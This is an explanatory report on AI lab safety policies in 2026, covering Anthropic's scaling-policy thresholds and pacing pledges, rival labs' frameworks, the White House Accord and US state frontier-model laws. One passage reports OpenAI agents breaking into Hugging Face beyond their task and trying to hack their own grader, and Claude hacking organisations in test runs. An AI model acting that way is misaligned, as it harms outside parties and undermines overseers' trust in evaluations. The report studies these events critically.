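Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) gives two ways to reach the threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, plausibly because of automated research. In the policy's example of a normal year, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a combined factor of 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a factor of 81.

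Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (8 July 2026) adds another comparison. The rate of progress must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without significant AI help. Suppose progress used to run at a factor of 9 a year and would now have slowed to 3, but AI tools have kept it at 9. Under the April comparison, Anthropic is making two years of progress in one, because 3 × 3 = 9. Under the July comparison, it would need a factor of 81, or 9 × 9. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to capture the onset of dramatic self-improvement, not AI that merely offsets a slowdown.

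The April version also clarified that Anthropic may pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover, which Anthropic (2026) says was already true. It added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases to make its models safer. So the policy permitted Anthropic's November 2026 pause in general releases whether or not a competitor clause applied.

Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

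#### The threshold in November 2026

On 9 November, Anthropic published a system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, for Claude Mythos 5.2. In it, the company wrote that the model did not meet the threshold for automated research, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) considers the two statements compatible, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is going.

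They still leave Appendix A hard to apply. The delay clauses are about a highly capable model, but a company can meet the threshold through its pace of progress, which isn't a property of any one model. The filing doesn't identify the future models or give a date, so an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic "will imminently develop" a highly capable model. Even if it will, the lead clause would apply only with clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. OpenAI was level with Anthropic on the Epoch Capabilities Index that month, so Anthropic would have struggled to find such evidence, and the clause probably required no delay.

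The date of crossing is also open to dispute. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic had tightened one week earlier. By METR's calculation, the figures in Anthropic's private report implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by then. Whether a result this close to the threshold counts as crossing it is a matter of judgement, and Anthropic makes the final decision.

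UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic is considering updating the policy again to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

### The clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two levels for each, "High" and "Critical". If another developer produces or releases a system at one of these levels without comparable safeguards, the framework allows OpenAI to reduce its own requirements in that field.

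OpenAI first has to confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. An internal safety group advises, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. The clause gives OpenAI no extra duties when it is ahead.

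Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, has a broader and vaguer condition. Google DeepMind describes some precautions as recommendations for the industry because they do society little good unless every relevant developer adopts them. Its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. The passage does not specify what would trigger a departure from the protocols or how far Google DeepMind may depart from them, and it does not commit the company to announcing a departure.

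Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 defines danger in a way that depends partly on competitors, although it has no separate clause about them. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack if the company could not reduce the risk. Once a rival sells a model with the same ability, Meta's model may no longer count as unique, and so may fall below the threshold without any change to its safeguards.

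### One case under each policy

Suppose a lab has just trained a model that leads its closest rival by two months on an index of AI research ability, so the rival will probably match it in two months. The model crosses the policy's threshold for automated research, and the lab needs four months to finish its safeguards. The lab trails the same rival on an index of hacking ability, and the rival already sells its stronger model with weak safeguards. The reliability of these indices is a separate problem.

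| Policy | Effect of the two-month lead in AI research | Effect of trailing in hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | None: the lab pauses for four months | None, short of an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, version 2 | The lab may reduce its safeguards if the rival is about to cross the threshold without equivalent ones | None, as hacking was not a formal threshold |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Probably no delay, and at most two months | None, as the policy has no threshold for hacking |
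| OpenAI | No loosening until the rival has the same capability | The lab may loosen its safeguards on hacking, but must keep them stronger than the rival's |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear: the lab could cite the rival's lack of similar protocols | The same |
| Meta | None, as the framework did not cover automated research | The lab could argue that its model does not uniquely enable an attack |

Under version 3.4, the outcome depends on how the lab interprets its two-month lead. If a rival that will catch up in two months counts as one that will "soon" have a highly capable model, the lead clause never applies. If the lab decides that two months is a significant lead, it has to delay, but only until the rival catches up. It would then be free to go ahead with safeguards that needed two more months of work. The lab could not avoid the clause by citing the hacking index, because a lead under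 this policy concerns only automated research.

By contrast, OpenAI's clause gives the lab extra freedom in the field where it trails but not in the field where it leads, at least until the rival catches up. This makes some sense if the aim is to avoid useless safeguards, since safeguards on the second-best hacking model stop few attacks while a better model is available without them.

### The collective action argument

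Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. It uses this argument to defend both keeping up with competitors and making its own safety duties depend on them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reports.

The argument depends on a quantitative premise that Anthropic doesn't supply. If three labs each add one percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe and the careful one pauses, its point disappears. The pause makes the world less safe only if the lab's absence raises the combined risk from the other two by more than a point, or raises later risks by enough to outweigh the gain. That could happen if the careful lab's research or example strongly restrains the others, but if they mostly ignore it, pausing would reduce the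 total risk.

Anthropic (2026) also gave more practical reasons in its announcement of version 3.0. It said that tests had proved too ambiguous to show when a model crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the later safeguards looked impossible for one company to implement alone. The think tank RAND had said that meeting its highest security standard, which is meant to stop the most capable state attackers, was "currently not possible".

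Karnofsky adds that the old policy distorted Anthropic's assessment of its own models. Announcing that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to stop for years, so its staff had a strong reason to conclude that it hadn't. He prefers a policy that lets Anthropic admit that a risk is high without automatically having to pause. This is a good argument against the old rule, but a weaker version of the problem remains in Appendix A, because Anthropic still has a reason not to find that it is in the lead.

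He also doubts that a lone pause would persuade anyone. In the political climate of early 2026, he expected it to make Anthropic look alarmist and to encourage competitors, some of whom would see an opportunity. He thinks the leader of a race is in the best position to propose a draw. Williams and Freund, by contrast, think a pause would have credibly shown that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted governments to act. They think a Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies going ahead will not have the same effect.

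One commenter objected that a company's caution is not permanent. If a lab drops its promises so it can keep up with an incautious rival, it may end up moving just as fast, and it is then no longer clear why the world should prefer that lab to lead.

### Whether every lab can call itself behind

A clause that applies only to the leader has no effect if no lab acknowledges that it is leading. Suppose two labs are about equally close to a highly capable model, and both have adopted Appendix A. Neither can see the other's unreleased models, so neither has clear evidence that it is ahead. Both may continue, even if both are honest and each would gladly have stopped had it known that the other would too.

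A lab could close this gap by promising to delay unless it had clear evidence that a competitor was close behind. Karnofsky rejects a similar rule, under which Anthropic would pause unless it had evidence of what its competitors were doing, because that rule could commit the company to a major sacrifice that nobody thought was a good idea. He describes Appendix A as a signal of intentions that is not meant to solve the coordination problem, and he considers both its benefits and its drawbacks "pretty low". But he thinks it could help prevent a race to the bottom if every relevant company published strong evidence about its own safety.

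Clauses that let a lab loosen its safeguards have a different weakness. OpenAI's clause requires it to stay more protective than the other developer, so two labs that had the same clause and watched only each other could not take turns undercutting each other. But if a third lab had hardly any safeguards, both could drop to just above its level, as long as each judged that its own change added little to the overall risk. That judgement becomes easier to make when the third lab is already causing more harm.

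In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz puts the objection more bluntly, saying that Anthropic commits to safety if it is in the lead, "then and only then". That is too strong, because the ASL-3 protections don't depend on a lead, and the clause on competitors with strong safety measures can require a delay even when Anthropic isn't ahead. But he is right that version 3.0 has no gate that a model must pass before release. He also argues that a company must firmly commit to keeping the practical ability to pause, or it won't be ready to pause when it matters.

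In a companion piece, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for admitting the change openly, because he thinks officially breaking a commitment now shows more integrity than silently breaking it later. Williams and Freund reached a similar view, though their initial reaction was "rather negative". They think Anthropic could have kept the pledge and actually paused, kept it and used the escape clause when the time came, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option because the escape clause would have rewarded Anthropic for describing its own contribution to the risk as small. They also saw less to lose than some other critics did, because they had thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause.

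They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. Eleven had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, many modelled on Anthropic's. They also think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before it deploys models above a certain capability. Neither would put it far behind a competitor, so the collective action argument gives it little reason to refuse.

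All these clauses also apply only as long as the company keeps them. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in less than five months in 2026. If it were clearly ahead and facing a long delay, its board could approve an amendment after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic would have to publish the new text by the day it took effect.

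## The 2026 pledges to slow the frontier

Anthropic announced delays in the autumn of 2026, although the competitor clauses in its policy probably did not require them. In September Amodei argued that the whole field should slow down. On 30 November he described what the company was doing alone and what he wanted Congress to require of every frontier lab.

### What pacing means

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) used "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm that they do. Training and technical progress would continue, and he expected progress to still seem fast.

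Amodei gave two reasons for raising this in September. AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry that summer, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. The agents broke into the AI startup Hugging Face with stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. They also tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet. Anthropic had also had milder incidents. Its staff reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations.

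Amodei thinks the 2023 calls to slow down made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of advanced ones. Researchers can learn a lot from current models, so he believes an extra year or two of alignment research would greatly reduce the risk.

"Pacing the Frontier" is also the name of a petition asking the US government to help pace AI development. According to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief, more than 1,100 AI workers signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

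The September plan had three steps. The first was to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and it was the only step the company committed to taking alone. The second was for labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. The third was for democratic governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

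In November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for a US law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The table compares the principles with what Anthropic already does.

| Subject | Anthropic alone | Proposed law for all frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Before more powerful training runs, approved by its own Responsible Scaling Officer | Before every frontier training run or internal deployment, with disclosure of serious incidents |
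| Testing | Its own tests and voluntary outside ones | Mandatory tests by government or licensed outsiders, who could block releases and internal training |
| Embedded evaluators | Invited by the company | Required |
| New models in capabilities research | 14-day wait | Wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend |
| Pace | Next training run delayed, general releases on hold | No training or deployment beyond set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety |

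The measures in the two columns also differ in how binding they are. Parekh reports that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could end the 14-day wait at any time without breaking its word. The promise about evaluators is firmer because Amodei described it in September as a unilateral commitment.

### Anthropic's four unilateral steps

#### The delay in pretraining

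Anthropic moved pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company measures the delay against its own schedule, regardless of rival models' positions. Amodei says the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, and that no incident prompted the decision.

Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale internal research continues. That makes the effective delay somewhat shorter than six weeks. At the middle estimate of algorithmic progress in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, six weeks of improvements help a training run as much as about 20% more compute would. The delayed model would arrive later but be slightly stronger than the one Anthropic would have started training in November.

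Moving staff may slow capabilities more. Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, mainly from its pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that it is now transferring more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. This is a small share of the company's roughly 5,300 employees, but far fewer people know how to train frontier models.

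Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Outsiders can't see when a training run starts, so they would have to take the company's word for that and for the original November date.

#### The hold on general releases

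Anthropic's release pause is the only one of the four steps that directly affects the public frontier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says the pause applies to the general release of new advanced models, while Business Today says the company delayed "some" of them. Models already on sale will stay on sale. The pause will end when Anthropic thinks its systems for detecting and preventing misuse are good enough.

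Anyone can check whether a new Claude model has gone on sale, but outsiders can't check whether the misuse detection has met a standard the company sets for itself. A release could also be hard to classify. If Anthropic launched a cheap model that scored just below Claude Fable 5.2, it could say the model wasn't a frontier model and the hold was still in place.

It is too early to see an effect. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so the hold was at most three weeks old when Amodei announced it. Anthropic had also released leading models on 1 and 22 September, and the longest gap between the three releases was 48 days. Until late December, outsiders could not tell a hold from a normal gap between releases.

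Anthropic apparently restricted its own use of a model in one case. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that the company also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. Scripps News quotes Amodei as calling the delays to internal and commercial launches "costly".

#### The 14-day wait

After training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work can begin as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the rule in full.

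When the rule applies depends on what "the frontier" means, and the quoted text doesn't define it. Suppose Anthropic trains a model that beats Fable 5.2 but trails OpenAI's best public model. The wait applies if the frontier is Anthropic's own previous best, but not if it is the best public model from any lab. If the frontier includes unreleased models at other labs, Anthropic can't know whether the rule applies.

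The wait also starts when training ends, when a lab would normally be testing a new model anyway. For part of the wait, then, the model may have done little research even without the pledge. Only someone with access to the company's internal records could tell how large that part is.

Amodei's proposed legal wait is four to six times as long as Anthropic's 14 days. It would cover a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", so it might not apply to small updates that would trigger Anthropic's own rule. A qualified agency could lengthen the legal wait substantially, whereas Anthropic alone decides whether to lengthen or drop its own.

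Neither wait delays research by its full length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make them s times as fast, a wait of W days sets them back by:

delay = W × (1 − 1/s)

| Effect of the new model on research speed | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% faster (s = 1.1) | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8.2 days |
| Twice as fast (s = 2) | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

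Anthropic's current models are probably closer to the first row. Several generations of models, along with causes other than AI, contributed to the doubling in development speed that METR found. So the 14-day rule now sets the company back by perhaps a day or two per model.

The wait would matter more under full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next. There could then be at most 26 generations a year under a 14-day wait, and only four to six under the legal one. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison roughly holds, because the wait would greatly slow a runaway process but have little effect on a slow one.

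#### Evaluators inside the company

The fourth step is meant to let outsiders verify the other three. It doesn't slow anything by itself or involve any measure of the frontier. An embedded evaluator could see when pretraining began, or which model was writing research code on the tenth day after training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to.

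METR began this work at Anthropic in October. In November it found that development had sped up, an awkward result for Anthropic, which had just called for a slowdown. That is some evidence that the arrangement is useful. But according to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. The public therefore cannot check the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

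Mowshowitz attributes the gaps in the evaluators' access to trade secrets, which even a well-meaning lab needs to protect. He also doubts that written risk assessments would restrain a lab that wanted to game them. In his view, Anthropic has already shown that a company can write one safety document for the law and another for its real decisions.

Amodei models the evaluators on the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors work for an authority that can punish the bank, while METR works inside Anthropic by invitation. METR can report that the company has broken the 14-day rule but can't force it to comply.

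### How rival labs answered

Parekh reports that within hours of the September essay, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had supported it, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented. Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Musk's whole reply, "Dario is right", committed his company xAI to nothing. Nadella added the condition that a handful of organisations must not control the mechanism.

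Two days later Altman gave a longer answer, covered in Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026). He thought labs could start earning trust without waiting for an antitrust exemption or a law, and that OpenAI needed the government's help mainly with international coordination. He disagreed with Amodei less than it sounds, because a lab can slow itself without an exemption but may need one to agree with its competitors on a slower pace.

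Altman also conceded that the labs' older safety frameworks had focused on deploying finished models and neglected what happens during development. OpenAI now writes an explicit safety case before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to greatly increase capabilities.

OpenAI also slowed its own work that month. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and on 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. The pause is as hard to verify as Anthropic's training delay, and OpenAI didn't give its length in a later account.

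OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, calls for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. A lab would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. These thresholds would not depend on what rivals had built, so even the lab in last place could reach one.

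OpenAI proposes using perplexity, alongside other tests, to locate the thresholds. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, or piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model's prediction is, on average, as uncertain as a choice between eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ. The company has begun publishing its own perplexity figures.

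The measure has serious weaknesses. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI also calculates its figures on its own internal code, so nobody else can reproduce them. A threshold based on perplexity alone could let a lab make a model much more capable through reinforcement learning without appearing to approach the limit.

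According to Diario TI, the two November proposals differ mainly in who decides. OpenAI relies on standards that labs agree among themselves, and doesn't say who would verify them or what would happen to a lab that ignored them. Amodei wants a law that lets regulators block training. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that, in a post accompanying the essay, Altman left society to answer the largest question, how much smarter than people AI should become.

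After Hassabis backed the September essay, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", the process that Amodei wants to slow.

### The White House Accord and China

President Trump dismissed the September essay, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". David Sacks, co-chair of Trump's council of science advisers, argued that Amodei should not be running Anthropic if he truly believed that frontier AI could end humanity.

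On 29 September, however, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Nadella attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The one-page document calls for four layers of control at each company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes them as technical controls on models in training and in use, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and keep models from hacking into systems.

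None of the four layers limits how fast capabilities may grow. A lab could double its rate of progress and still comply fully, provided that its controls worked and somebody audited them. The Accord names no common auditor or testing method. Trump called it "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable, though it leaves open the possibility that its measures might later become law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

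Amodei wrote in November that the Accord "advocated similar steps" to his proposal for embedded evaluators, which overstates the similarity. An outside auditor might visit once a year and read what the company provides, whereas he had asked for evaluators to have permanent access like an employee's. On signing day he told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

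No official Chinese answer to either essay is known. The closest thing to Amodei's third step is a hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House set up with China in September. He applauded the hotline, which could help the two governments understand an accident but doesn't restrict what either country builds. According to Freedom Bunker, Chinese labs have published weights for new flagship models nearly every month of 2026. Amodei's proposed law would not bind those labs. He wants to keep China behind by other means, including chip export controls and stronger protection against model theft.

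### The pledges and the dated record

Critics and supporters have seen Anthropic's steps as a real sacrifice, as publicity, as an attempt to protect leading companies, or as much too small. The order of events is relevant to all of these views.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei's first essay calls for slower progress |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Sol minutes later |
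| 28 September | OpenAI halts the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord |
| Late October | Anthropic's prospectus discloses the delay in pretraining |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2, and Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| 30 November | Amodei's second essay announces the delay, the release hold and the 14-day wait |

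#### A costly step

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", given how close together the leading US labs are. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest rival, the delay could use up half that lead. The transfers of senior staff also suggest that the commitment is serious, since a company that wanted only good publicity would have little reason to take leaders off its capabilities teams.

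The releases after the first essay weaken this reading but don't contradict it. Ten days after calling for slower progress, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which Mowshowitz judged clearly the best model available at the time. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, defended the company's releases by saying it had called for "pacing, not pausing". That is accurate, because Amodei's definition of pacing allows new models. But under that definition almost no release could count as a breach, so outsiders would need a measure of Anthropic's speed before and after September to know whether it had slowed. METR's comparison doesn't provide one, because its baseline ends in October 2025.

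#### A marketing move

One critic on X, quoted by Freedom Bunker, accused Anthropic of missing its training schedule by six weeks and presenting the delay as "heroic moral restraint". The best evidence on this charge is the prospectus, in which, according to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic told investors in late October that it had postponed pretraining of a new frontier model for more than a month to strengthen protections against theft of the weights.

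The company had therefore chosen the delay, and given a security reason for it, at least a month before Amodei presented it as part of pacing, so he didn't invent the explanation in November to cover a missed deadline. Anthropic could still have had technical trouble in October and cited security instead, though misleading investors in a prospectus is much riskier than exaggerating in an essay. The reported reason also expanded between the two documents, from protecting the weights to both protecting them and improving alignment.

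The timing of the essays leaves it unclear whether they were meant to help the share sale. Amodei published the second 11 days after trading began, too late to help sell the new shares. The first came while Anthropic was preparing its listing, and a warning that AI is becoming dangerously powerful can also advertise a company that makes it. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, so investors evidently didn't regard the announcement as a disaster. The rise is weak evidence of what they thought the training delay would cost, though, because the prospectus had already disclosed the delay and the shares had recently fallen below their offer price of $83.

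Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus supports a different criticism, that Anthropic described itself differently to investors. By his account, the prospectus said that pacing, apart from embedded evaluators, had to happen across the whole industry. It also presented AI that helps build better AI as the company's core business plan, and said Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. The steps announced in November go a little beyond the position in the prospectus, since Anthropic took them without waiting for anyone else. The 14-day wait also restricts the use of AI to build better AI, though by very little at present.

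#### An attempt to protect incumbents

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, argues that rules only rich labs can afford to follow would let those labs write the rules and shut out newcomers. He adds that Amodei, who says a lot about controlling AI, says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Mark Zuckerberg had objected in September, saying labs should police themselves without a "cartel".

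Amodei had answered a similar charge in August. According to Fortune (2026), he said that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, for instance by exempting companies that have low revenue or spend little on training.

The waiting period is consistent with his answer. It would apply to a lab that trained a significantly stronger model, while a smaller lab further back could use each new model immediately and catch up. Anthropic, as a joint leader, would be among the first to wait. Le Pogam's objection is stronger against the other requirements. A newcomer that reached the frontier would have to start paying for risk assessments, licensed testing and embedded evaluators, which it could afford less easily than Google. So even a law that exempted every small company could make it harder for one of them to become a fourth or fifth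 leading lab.

#### Far too little

Häggström, who thinks the race to superintelligence is likely to end in human extinction, calculates that if AI would escape human control after six more generations of Claude, six 14-day waits would delay that by 84 days. His assumptions are deliberately generous, including that research stops during each wait. If each new model makes research only 10% faster than the last, the formula above gives a total delay of about eight days for all six generations. Even if each model doubles the speed of research, the total is 42 days.

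The legal wait would gain considerably more time, 180 to 270 days over six generations that each double research speed. That is still less than the extra year or two that Amodei said in September he wanted. The rest would have to come from his capability thresholds, or from an agency using its power to extend the wait.

Häggström's deeper objection is that Amodei will impose the longer wait on Anthropic only if its competitors have to observe it too. He argues that someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever others do. He belongs to the SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness") camp, which the writer Scott Alexander has argued against and Mowshowitz has defended. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is an argument against stopping. It doesn't explain why a company that can accept a six-week delay on its own can't wait 60 days before using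 a new model in research. By the same formula, that wait would probably set the company back about a week.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, made a more practical criticism before either essay appeared. Responding to temporary slowdowns at the labs, he told Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. The November steps only partly meet this standard. The 14-day wait is predictable because it applies to every qualifying model, and embedded evaluators could verify it. The training delay and the release hold have no fixed end, since each lasts until Anthropic is satisfied with its own work.

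## How laws define frontier models and their developers

Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would need a legal definition of the frontier. Three US states and the European Union already have one. The states define a frontier model by the compute used to train it. The EU compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models and uses a compute threshold as a shortcut.

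| Law or proposal | Model test | Company test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | More than 10^26 FLOP | None | Revoked in 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Stricter duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | Same as California | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | In force from January 2027, main duties from 2028 |
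| Great American AI Act | Same as California | Same as California | Draft in the US House |
| EU AI Act | Matches or exceeds the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | None | Duties since August 2025 |

### The American threshold

The figure of 10^26 FLOP comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Maldonado writes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had crossed the threshold when Biden signed the order. California's legislature used the same figure in SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, and again in SB 53, which became law a year later.

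SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a lab can't stay under the threshold by moving compute from pretraining to later stages. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run it intends to take past the threshold, before it has a model to test.

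Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A small company's transparency report need only include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A "large frontier developer" is one that had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must also publish a safety framework, comply with it, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, including the risk from models it uses only internally.

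California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". But their definition of a frontier developer depends on the size of a company's training run, not on how its model compares with others. It therefore includes a company whose large training run produced a poor model, and excludes one that trained the best model in the world efficiently enough to stay below the threshold. The legislators recognised part of this problem, adding that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that California might then need another law.

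SB 53 also limits the argument from marginal risk that some labs' competitor clauses allow. It excludes the risk from information only if people can already get that information in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse a model that helps people build weapons by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same help.

#### New York's change of definition

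New York's original definition was more complicated. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. It also included models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million.

That clause would have missed most small companies that copy the leaders, even though it appears to cover them. The act's duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. The rules would therefore have covered a big lab's cheaper models but not those of a startup that spent $8 million distilling a rival's model.

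Governor Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 to align the act with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment text from the New York State Senate (2026) drops the cost floor and the distillation clause, and exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state. It also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. Revenue replaced compute as the test of a large developer, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

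Because of this last change, a startup that spends $3 billion on training but doesn't yet have anything to sell has only the basic duties, whereas it would have been a large developer under the first version.

#### Illinois and the federal proposals

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same definitions as California's law. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of each large frontier developer, starting in 2028.

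Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the three states' laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which effectively means every major frontier developer in the world. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard.

Congress has not passed its own definition, but the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would adopt California's. The advocacy group ARI (2026) says that Congress is weighing "a litany" of measures and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation.

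#### Too many models or too few

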